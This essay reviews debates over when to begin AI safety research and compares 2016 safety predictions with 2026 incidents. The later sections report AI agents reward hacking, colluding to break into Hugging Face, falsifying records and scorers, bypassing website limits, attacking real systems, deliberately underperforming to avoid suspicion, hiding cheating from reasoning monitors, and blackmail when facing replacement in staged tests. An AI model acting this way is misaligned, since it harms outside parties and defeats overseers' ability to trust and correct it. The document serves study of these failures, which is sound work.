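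The June update also introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news service written by MIRI's staff. It covers jobs, privacy, robots and low-quality AI content as well as extinction. MIRI hopes that people who come to read about the problems AI is causing now will become more willing to listen to its warnings about the long term.

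## Whether work on future systems can start too early

MIRI wanted researchers to start on the theory of future machines long before anyone could build them. Many AI researchers thought this was much too early. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the best-known objection in March 2016. He told a conference that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

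Ng had explained the comparison the year before, in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said people may colonise Mars in a few hundred years, and overpopulation might then become a serious problem there, but nobody can do anything productive about it now. Similarly, he said, AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, which was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that".

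His comparison combines three claims: that AGI is far off, that nobody can yet do useful work on its safety, and that people closer to the time will do the work better. A reader can accept one and reject the others. For example, AGI could be forty years away, but safety research would still need to start now if it will take that long.

Ng did not object to committees on the subject, though he did not want to sit on one. In December 2015 he had spoken at a symposium on the social effects of machine learning. Conn (2015) reported in *The AI Wars* that the speakers disagreed mostly about when safety work should start, not whether it should. Ng and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, thought that AGI was too distant to spend time on and that progress might well stall first. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, thought a change this large called for technical, social and legal preparation.

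### How far off AGI seemed

Ng expected a long wait for human-level AI because he thought it would need significantly different algorithms. Translation software had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people did. A graduate researcher writing in Motherboard's *It's Way Too Early to Be Afraid of a Superintelligent AI* had just spent a week failing to get a language system to handle the word "and", and thought that hardly anyone was trying to build general AI. *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity* predicted a "zoo" of specialised machines, each very good at its own task but very bad at everything else. General-purpose models have since proved that prediction wrong, although their abilities are still uneven.

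In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 193 of its fellows on behalf of Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asking when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence". AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 replied. None said within 10 years, 7.5 per cent said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent said in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said never. In *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, Etzioni added the last two figures and wrote that 92.5 per cent put superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

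That total combines very different forecasts. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 gave the same answer as one who expected it in the year 3000, and Etzioni grouped both with those who said never. Stuart Russell, who was publicly worried about the danger, had himself answered "more than 25 years". He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni could equally have reported that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. Etzioni also hadn't asked about a threat to humanity, whereas Nick Bostrom had done so in a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who answered Bostrom saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically.

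Dafoe and Russell's main point was that the case for concern did not depend on AGI being near. To support it, they asked whether people should also ignore climate change because its worst effects were decades away. They also recalled that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later.

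The Rutherford story shows that experts can be too sceptical, but they can also be too hopeful. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would outplay people at chess within ten years, and it took forty. One weakness of the climate comparison is that greenhouse gases build up while governments wait, so delay makes the problem bigger, whereas it's hard to name anything in the AI of 2016 that was building up in the same way. A better reason to start early is that the research may take a very long time. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* had already given this reason in 2014. It predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than most AI scientists expected, but said that making it safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination.

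Whether work can start too early depends on how far away AGI is compared with how long the work will take. If the research needs 30 years, researchers should start today if AGI is 30 years off, but can wait if it is 300 years off. Dafoe and Russell's reply therefore answers Etzioni, whose horizon was only 25 years, but not Ng, who was thinking of centuries. Answering Ng requires arguing that his forecast was wrong, or at least far too confident. Open Philanthropy made the second argument in an early review. It considered the date of AGI highly uncertain, and concluded that such extreme uncertainty favoured preparing when the danger was plausible and the stakes were so large.

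### The White House report

In October 2016 the White House published its conclusions from that summer's meetings on AI, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprinted the main passages. Officials agreed with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and thought that concern about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". They reasoned that a government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. It should address the less extreme risks that were already visible, such as those to security and privacy, and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

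This was milder than Ng's position, since it included money for long-term research, and MIRI called the result "very promising". The claim about policy was reasonable for a government that was mostly writing rules for cars and drones. It is less convincing for research funding, because agent foundations research was of no use to a car company, and only a funder who took the long-term fears seriously would have paid for it. The right policies may also be very different once AGI looks close. For example, MIRI now wants an international halt, which nobody would propose to protect privacy.

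Barack Obama was more relaxed than his officials. In an interview with *Wired* that MIRI quoted, he said that if people watched for signs of general intelligence over the next 30 to 50 years, their children or grandchildren would "see it coming and figure it out".

That plan needs a warning that comes early enough. The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists several that Etzioni later suggested: fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, machines that formulate their own learning problems, and machines that pass limited versions of the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in conversation. He thought the full Turing test would come too late to serve as a warning. Waymo's driverless taxis are arguably one of these signs. But a warning five years before AGI would leave enough time only for research that takes three years, not for research that takes ten.

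### What researchers could do in 2016

Researchers soon showed that useful work was already possible. When the White House asked the public for comments, Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, submitted four topics that he called "shovel ready". Two of them, scalable oversight and reward hacking, were also in *Concrete Problems*. The others were interruptibility, which means removing a system's incentive to resist being stopped, and value learning, which means working out what people want even when they don't behave rationally. A year later, OpenAI and DeepMind had made progress on scalable oversight with their backflip experiment.

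Staff at OpenAI and MIRI told the White House that the work should start early, though they had different work in mind. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wanted public money for methods that would let AI learn what its users want without specific rules, so that researchers wouldn't have to react to serious problems after they occurred. Andrew Critch of MIRI was more worried about researchers' habits. He wrote that in machine learning it is often quicker to build something and see what happens than to work out the result beforehand. He thought this would be a bad way to approach superintelligence, and that people needed a theory they could use before testing such a machine. He also wanted AI researchers to learn from computer security, where researchers commonly spend a large part of their budget trying to break into their own systems.

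Still, Bostrom's topics were ready for work largely because researchers could study small versions of them in 2016. The Motherboard writer objected more narrowly that people had "basically no idea what a general AI would look like" and so could not prepare for one. This is a fair criticism of work that depends on the details of a future design. Nobody in 2016 could have studied how a chatbot learns to flatter the people who rate its answers, because no such chatbots existed. The criticism applies much less to work on flawed reward functions, which can arise in any system that learns from a score.

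### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

The best argument for leaving research to later comes from Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute who was worried about AI. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord examined when people should do different kinds of work on existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Ord wrote that we are "nearsighted with respect to time", because a distant threat is hard to make out. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may discover that other risks were greater, that other parts of the AI problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. People may also build tools later that make the same work much easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth of the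 same research done later.

He thought other kinds of work were worth more if people did them early:

- Course setting: if a field is heading the wrong way, it loses less by turning early.
- Self-improvement: a degree is more useful at the start of a career than near the end, because there is more time to use it.
- Growth: an hour spent bringing people into a field could produce a hundred hours of work later.
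- Serial depth: some work has stages that must come in order, as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. Hiring more people at the last minute doesn't help much.

Of Ord's reasons for starting early, serial depth is the one that would justify a long theoretical programme, and he was least sure of it. The business examples he knew of suggested a lead of a couple of years at most. He recommended spending the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and doing more of the research on particular risks in later decades. He allowed for some early research if it helped people learn whether a risk was real or gave the subject enough academic standing to attract many more researchers.

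*Concrete Problems* fits that exception very well. It gave mainstream researchers a respectable way into the subject, and would have done so even if none of its proposed experiments had worked. MIRI's early writing also helped found the field. Logical induction is harder to justify in Ord's terms, because it was specific research for machines whose design nobody knew.

### The case for hedging

Ord's colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out a reason for early research that Ord had missed, and Ord added a note about it to his essay. One more safety researcher today makes much more difference if AGI comes early than if it comes late, because far fewer people will have worked on its safety by then. Research that assumes an early arrival can therefore be a good use of time even if that arrival is unlikely.

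Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared two cases, AGI within 20 years (S, for soon) and AGI in 20 to 70 years (L, for later). He assumed that each doubling of the total effort on a problem adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it, which is a sensible guess when nobody knows how difficult the problem is. An extra year of work is then worth an amount proportional to 1/r, where r is all the effort the problem will ever get. It does ten times as much good on a problem that will get 100 years of work as on one that will get 1,000. The value of an extra year on the soon problem, divided by its value on the later one, is

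(p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S),

where p is the probability of facing the problem and n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be.

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the institute for estimates. The middle answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. The researchers thought AGI was four to five times as likely to come later as it was to come soon, yet by this calculation an extra year of work was about three times as valuable if it prepared for AGI coming soon. He also tried a model in which work done today attracts more people to the problem, so that effort keeps growing. In that model, preparing for AGI coming later was about one and a half times as valuable as preparing for it coming soon.

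Only five to eight people gave each estimate, and they disagreed widely. In the first model, multiplying all the lowest answers gives 0.12 and multiplying all the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither problem was overwhelmingly more valuable to work on, and that the possibility that AGI would come soon probably deserved more attention than it was getting. He suspected that people neglected it partly because of embarrassment. If AGI has a 1 per cent chance of coming soon, anyone who spends twenty years preparing for that will almost certainly look foolish afterwards.

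### An invented example

A hypothetical example shows how to weigh the reasons to wait against the reasons to start. Suppose a piece of safety research takes ten years, in stages that must be done in sequence, and AGI is equally likely to arrive in 5, 15 or 25 years.

If researchers start now, they will have done half the work by the time AGI arrives in the 5-year case and all of it in the other two, for an average of (50 + 100 + 100)/3, or 83 per cent. If they start in 10 years, they will have done none of it in the first case, half in the second and all in the third, for an average of 50 per cent.

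Now suppose late work has a 90 per cent chance of being relevant, because by then people can see what AGI will look like. Its expected value is 0.9 × 50 per cent, or 45 per cent of the full benefit. If early work has a probability p of being relevant, its expected value is p × 83 per cent, so it is the better choice only if p is greater than 54 per cent.

Early research clearly fails this test if Ord was right that it may be worth less than a tenth as much as later research. Research on reward hacking probably passed in 2016, because examples of it already existed. For a theory of ideal reasoning, 54 per cent would have been an optimistic estimate.

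The example assumes that half-finished research is half as useful as finished research. Some theories are useless until they are complete. For those, an early start has a two in three chance of finishing in time and a late start has a one in three chance, which lowers the threshold to 45 per cent. The example also treats the choice as all or nothing, but in practice a few people can start early and tell the others about their own mistakes.

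### Forecasts in 2016 and in 2026

Forecasters now expect AGI much sooner than they did when Ng made his remark. An extract in Nautilus from Ord's book *The Precipice* gives the result of another 2016 survey of AI researchers, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives two forecasts from 2022, by the forecasting site Metaculus and by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published new estimates on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a much longer timeline than theirs in a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast.

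| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Etzioni's survey, 2016 | Superintelligence | After 2041 or never, for 92.5% |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2016 | AI does every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% chance by 2061 |
| Metaculus, 2022 | AGI | 50% chance by 2041 |
| Cotra, 2022 | AI that transforms the world | Median of 2040 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human ones without AI | Likely in 2027 |
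| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

These milestones differ, and AI that can replace a research team may still be unable to do many other jobs. The 2016 survey and Erdil's forecast are the most comparable, because both concern something like full automation. Erdil is one of the more cautious forecasters of 2026, but his date is still 21 years earlier than the survey's. Ng's estimate of hundreds or thousands of years now looks badly wrong.

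The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. It relies heavily on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. METR would not have been surprised if progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before.

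The group has also changed its mind quickly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the speed in the group's published scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the group calculated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. A forecast that moves this much in a year could move again, in either direction. Ord's later essay, *Broad Timelines*, argues that there isn't enough evidence to pin down a date, so people should plan for a wide range of dates.

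### What short forecasts change

The middle row below shows the original version of the invented example. The bottom row changes the dates to 2027, 2031 and 2040, as seen from the end of 2026.

| AGI equally likely in | Work done if started now | Work done if started in ten years | Chance of relevance that early work needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 35 or 45 years | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 5, 15 or 25 years | 83% | 50% | 54% |
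| 1, 5 or 14 years | 53% | 13% | 23% |

If AGI is at least 25 years away, Ng is right, because researchers who wait lose nothing and can see the problem better. If AGI arrives on the dates expected in 2026, researchers who wait ten years will do almost none of the work in time, so starting early is better even if the work has only about a one in four chance of being relevant. Cotton-Barratt's calculation shifts in the same direction. If AGI is four times as likely within his 20-year period, which ends in 2035, as after it, and his colleagues' other estimates stay the same, his first model favours work on the case where AGI comes soon by 60 to 1 and his second by 12 to 1.

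But the bottom row also weakens the case for slow theory. Starting now is better than waiting, but researchers on average finish only 53 per cent of a ten-year programme. If the theory is useless until it is complete, it is ready in time in only one case out of three. On the same dates, researchers would finish an average of 78 per cent of a three-year set of experiments. In 2016, MIRI could defend agent foundations by saying that AGI might be many decades away, but that defence gets weaker as the forecasts get shorter.

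Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon also revive the idea of leaving the work to later researchers, who might now be machines. If AI can replace the best human researchers in 2027, it might do ten years of safety research in far less time. OpenAI's superalignment team was planning something similar in 2023. But people would still need a way to judge the machines' safety research before relying on it, which is a problem of scalable oversight, and they would have to make progress on that problem before handing over the rest.

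## Which failures predicted in 2016 have appeared in general-purpose systems

The models of 2026 are far more capable than anything researchers could test in 2016, so they can be used to check what each side expected of stronger systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and MIRI's machine-learning agenda listed ways in which systems could go wrong, without predicting when. Such lists are hard to refute, because a failure that hasn't happened yet may still happen. A more useful test is how closely later events match the mechanism each paper described.

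| Expected failure | Who described it in 2016 | Where it has appeared | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating to get a high score | Both | Training and tests at several companies | Close |
| Tampering with whatever computes the score | Both | Attempts in a real incident, and simulations | Close |
| Passing a cheap check while failing a thorough one | Both | Training runs | Close |
| Recognising a trap meant to catch cheating | *Concrete Problems* | Tests | Close |
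| Doing damage that the objective ignores | Both | Real websites and a company's own computers | Partial |
| Acting wrongly in unfamiliar conditions | Both | Tests connected to the internet by mistake | Partial |
| Gathering access and resources that help with almost any goal | MIRI | A real incident | Partial |
| Causing accidents while still learning | *Concrete Problems* | Rule-breaking during training | Weak |
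| Resisting being switched off | MIRI | Staged scenarios | Staged only |

Most of the evidence comes from the companies that built the models, and they decide what to publish. It is therefore better for showing that a failure exists than for estimating how common it is.

### Cheating for a score

Both sides expected systems to cheat, and both thought a system might even interfere with its own reward. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a physical component, such as a sensor or circuit, always has to compute the score. A system with a broad enough range of actions could alter that computation and give itself the maximum score. MIRI's example was the sandwich-making robot that seizes its reward button. Amodei and colleagues thought this problem might not arise in the simple systems of 2016 but could become more severe in systems that act over longer periods.

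In July 2026 something very similar happened on a large scale. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) can attack software through a specified weakness. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

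Some 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's tasks are, by mistake, impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found a way to exchange messages with other agents, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it.

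The agents could have submitted those answers for full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a second check would examine the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had found the answer improperly. OpenAI was not using such a check, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to swap the software they were supposed to attack for an easier target, falsify their own records or tamper with the scoring. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thought their main motive was to learn how the scorer worked, more than to steal answers.

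The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours beforehand took part. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

This closely matches what both papers described, although the agents found no general way to fool the scorer in the week METR studied. It also goes well beyond the boat race, because these agents reasoned about the scorer and planned around it, while the boat-racing system found its lagoon by chance. The agents also collected credentials and gained control of other computers, which helped with whatever they tried next. MIRI had expected capable systems to gather such resources, but it was thinking of systems with lasting goals, and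 these agents were trying to pass a test.

The investigation did not cover how training had produced this behaviour. Anthropic tested one explanation by training a model to cheat. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained one of Anthropic's larger models on 80 environments, each a set of tasks with software to score them. Earlier models had cheated in some of these environments, and reviewers had found that the rest were open to cheating.

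The model, called Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it then broke out of its enclosure, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

Another language model simulated the computers under attack, so Hacker-Opus did no real damage. The researchers also deliberately chose faulty environments, which make up a much smaller share of a normal training run. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding a lot of cheating can cause attacks like the one on Hugging Face. It is still a guess that such rewards caused that attack, and Qi and colleagues called them only a plausible risk factor.

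### Cheap checks

Amodei and colleagues expected supervisors to save time by relying on signs of good work that are quick to check, such as a lack of visible dirt in an office, instead of spending hours examining the office. A robot trained on this sign can score well by hiding the dirt.

In 2026 models, a common and easily obtained sign of behaviour is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for cheating accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to cheating became 61 per cent less frequent during the run, while features of the model's solutions associated with cheating became 26 per cent more common. The share of its cheating that the model did not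 mention rose from about 11.2 per cent to about 36.4 per cent.

If the 26 per cent rise reflects the number of times the model cheated, every 100 cases at the start had become 126 by the end. Cases the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46, while those it did mention fell from about 89 to about 80. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen slightly less cheating, even though the total had risen.

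In a comparable run where the scoring ignored the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. Dragan and Popa (2026) gave the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic made the same mistake, accidentally training on written reasoning in a fraction of its runs. It also describes a failure almost identical to the one about the robot and the bleach, in which a reward meant to encourage honesty taught Claude Mythos Preview to add too many disclaimers and caveats. The model had also begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. In February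 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove these habits.

Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, which made supervision harder. In April it therefore froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems. Its reviewers sometimes dismissed genuine warnings as false alarms.

METR had a similar difficulty at OpenAI, where it had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to study. It gave much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, although about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had been copies of the same model. These readers made mistakes that METR did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR could not rule out that they had lied. Ten years after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated scalable oversight with a robot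 deciding which rubbish to throw away, the problem limited what anyone could learn about a real attack.

### Damage on the way to a goal

*Concrete Problems* warned that a system would damage things its objective left out, even for a tiny advantage, like a robot that knocks over a vase in its path. On 4 July, a few days before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used one of the company's internal software stores so heavily that it went down. The outage was the kind of side effect the paper described, because no agent needed the store to fail.

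Other cases involved websites outside the company. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four things that Claude models did without authorisation:

- They ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw in its software.
- They submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- They worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
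- They used link-shortening services to get around limits in their own browsing tool.

Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local governments. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

The vase example matches fairly well in form, since Claude did something harmful while pursuing a task. The two cases in which Claude worked around limits fit less well, because somebody had put those barriers there on purpose, whereas nobody had told the robot about vases. In 2016 the obvious remedy was a more complete objective, but in these cases the designers had already thought of the constraint.

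Amodei and colleagues had also suggested keeping a system out of places where it could easily do damage, such as keeping a robot with a bucket of water away from sensitive electronics. Anthropic did roughly this afterwards. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

In an earlier group of incidents, which Anthropic considered much more serious, Claude models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and it had a real connection. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

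This resembles distributional shift, because an attack that is harmless in a simulation does harm outside it. Both sides in 2016 wanted systems that notice when their situation is unfamiliar. But Claude had evidence that the internet was real, and in Anthropic's preliminary view it may have interpreted that evidence so that it could keep believing it was in a simulation, which Anthropic called motivated reasoning. Anthropic also found recklessness, meaning that the model was willing to do harm for the narrow goal of passing the test.

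In September, Anthropic tried to separate these explanations by editing a transcript to include stronger signs that the systems under attack were real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still attacked. The unfamiliar setting therefore explains only part of what happened.

### A growing pull towards the grader

An automated process called a grader scores a model's work. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what the developers want behaves identically to one that does what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two models apart.

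Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a piece of work.

Let b₁ be the rate at which the model breaks its promise when it has learned that the grader rewards finishing, and b₂ the rate when it has learned that the grader rewards honesty. The pull of the grader is

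D = b₁ − b₂.

If the model pays no attention to either party, D is zero. If it sides with the leadership, D is negative.

| Version of OpenAI's o3 | b₁ | b₂ | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate is based on about 300 trials. The choice was often explicit in the late version's reasoning. Across 14 coding tests in which the grader and the other party preferred different styles of code, the tendency to favour the grader's preference also increased on average, though the amount varied by test.

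Both versions come from a training run meant to make o3 more capable, without any safety training, so the figures do not describe the product OpenAI sold. They do show the model becoming more responsive during training to what it believed about its grader, a trend the 2016 papers only hinted at. Amodei and colleagues expected more reward hacking as systems and their environments became more complex, but they did not say that ordinary training would have this effect.

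Training a model to cheat strengthens the effect. When Højmark and colleagues studied a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat, the average pull rose from 33 points to 86. They also cite a 2025 study led by Monte MacDiarmid, which found that training on open reward hacking made models misbehave in new situations as well.

In a few examples that the researchers selected, a model recognised the experiment, treated the grader's stated preference as a trap, and sided with the users or the leadership for that reason. *Concrete Problems* had warned that a capable system might recognise a trip wire. Højmark and colleagues describe a stranger case from Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model. The model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

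A model could also seek high marks in order to achieve something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. That would be close to MIRI's fear that a system would resist attempts to change it. Højmark and colleagues did not try to detect such a motive. While a grader is watching, a model with this motive behaves just like one that seeks only high marks.

### What the 2016 lists left out

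Amodei and colleagues illustrated the safety problems they described with systems that learn from rewards or from labelled examples. They said that other kinds of AI were possible, but did not discuss the method that later produced general-purpose systems, which was to train a model first to predict enormous amounts of text.

A model that has learned from so much writing has a good idea of what people mean, which changes the problem. Much of the 2016 work was about getting a system to understand what its designers wanted, from MIRI's example of an unwanted toxic sandwich to OpenAI's hope for a "common sense" reward. A 2026 model can easily explain why nobody wants a toxic sandwich. But METR (2025) found that the models that cheated in its tests were aware that users did not want them to. In ExploitGym, the agents were told to use only the specified weakness, and they discussed this rule at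 length while looking for ways around it.

Both sides gave examples of failures that can occur even when a system understands what people want. A robot that seizes its own reward button, for instance, may know what its owner wants. Still, neither paper predicted that systems would understand instructions this well so long before they could be trusted to follow them.

Both lists also considered one system at a time, apart from the people around it. At OpenAI, agents divided up the work, assigned one another jobs and recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' chances of passing. One agent handed its notes to a newly arrived agent that had more time left. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of this behavior. A safety method that works on a single copy may not be enough when hundreds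 of copies can pool what they learn.

METR could say a lot about why the agents acted as they did because the agents had written out their reasoning in ordinary language. Researchers in 2016 had no such record from the boat-racing agent, and neither list assumed that this helpful evidence would be available. Google's accident shows how easily training can make it less reliable.

### Failures that have not appeared

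No published case shows a model in real use pursuing a lasting goal of its own against its developers. Qi and colleagues looked for signs of this in Hacker-Opus, which had strong encouragement to misbehave, and found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. It appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and misbehaving earned no reward.

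The real incidents are similar. Anthropic's models never left the exercises they were given, never tried to hide what they had done, and in some cases tried to stop. OpenAI's agents did falsify records, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained faked actions. But the trials were small, and wherever an agent explained itself, it was trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit such sabotage.

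Amodei and colleagues also worried that a system whose reward depends on a person might coerce or harm that person. This has happened only in staged scenarios. Anthropic found that leading models would take harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. In the blackmail scenario, the model had information that it was about to be replaced, so this is also the closest example here of a system resisting shutdown. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. In more recent scenarios, models have misbehaved in subtler ways, such as altering records or steering a human colleague.

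Some of the reassuring evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment tests. Ordinary tests of Hacker-Opus gave little sign of a problem, although it attacked outside companies in simulations. Anthropic (2025) argued that its models of summer 2025 posed no significant risk of sabotage that could contribute to a catastrophe, but that was a judgement about weaker models. The most extreme predictions of 2016 were about a superintelligence, which does not exist yet.

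### Whether these are ordinary engineering faults

A sceptic can accept that all these incidents happened and still deny that they support the fears of 2016. On this view, people set impossible tests, left a network connection open and put a penalty in the wrong place, and the software did what anyone should have expected. The Next Web argued roughly this about Anthropic's incidents, writing that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". If so, correcting the human mistakes should be enough to stop the behaviour.

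Google's training run best supports the sceptic's view. The penalty was applied to text it should not have covered, and in a comparable run without this fault, the model did not stop admitting that it was cheating. But the fault explains only this change, since the model had been cheating from the start and had admitted it most of the time.

The sceptic is also right that an open connection turned Anthropic's tests into real attacks. A sealed test would have protected the companies involved, but it would not have changed the model, since Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when the transcript made it clearer that the targets were real. The unauthorised actions on websites are even harder to blame on a faulty set-up, because in several of them Claude worked around a restriction that was in place. Developers can close each gap with ordinary engineering once they know about it, but they depend on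 finding the gaps before the model does.

OpenAI made two engineering mistakes. It gave the agents impossible tasks, which supplied much of their motive, and it isolated them poorly, which gave them the means. Yet a human engineer given an impossible test will usually complain, and very few would break into another company to find out how it is graded. Hundreds of agents did so after recognising that it was out of bounds. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one.

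Hacker-Opus is evidence for both readings. Its misconduct came from faulty training environments, and Anthropic says that such faults contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. The sceptic can therefore fairly reply that the answer is to build better environments. Anthropic has tried very hard to do this, with automated reviews, a month-long freeze and a new certification system, but some faulty environments still get through. This fits Amodei and colleagues' view that bad objectives do not come only from careless designers.

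The o3 experiment is the hardest case for the sceptic because nobody has identified a fault to repair. As OpenAI trained the model to be more capable, it became more inclined to do what it thought the grader wanted. The sceptic's best reply is that this run left out safety training, which might have prevented the problem. Højmark and colleagues doubt that safety training would be enough, because a model that correctly guesses what its grader wants will get full marks there too, leaving nothing for the training to correct.

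## Whether safety methods tested on weaker systems will hold for stronger ones

The boat-racing program of 2016 and OpenAI's agents of 2026 both cheated to raise a score, so at least one kind of failure has carried over from a very weak system to a far stronger one. The fixes developed on weaker systems may not carry over. In 2017, people could compare a simulated robot's backflips at a glance, but they can't compare two long mathematical proofs that way. Researchers can therefore correctly predict how future AI will fail without having a fix that works on it.

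People who trust experiments on existing models and people who don't disagree mainly about whether safety methods will keep working as systems improve. If the methods do, fixing current AI is good preparation for the AI that comes next. If they don't, success with current models could make people overconfident when they most need to be careful.

In MIRI's 2016 machine-learning agenda, Taylor and colleagues considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on the system not knowing something it could find out, or failing to think of a particular strategy. The trip wire in *Concrete Problems* is a solution of this kind.

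### The case for carry-over

People who expect present methods to carry over reason roughly as follows:

- Developers will build stronger AI with much the same techniques they use now.
- Its abilities will grow in steps small enough to test.
- When a safety method starts to fail, people will notice while the damage is still limited.
- So researchers can repair their methods at each step, and don't need one that works on every possible system.

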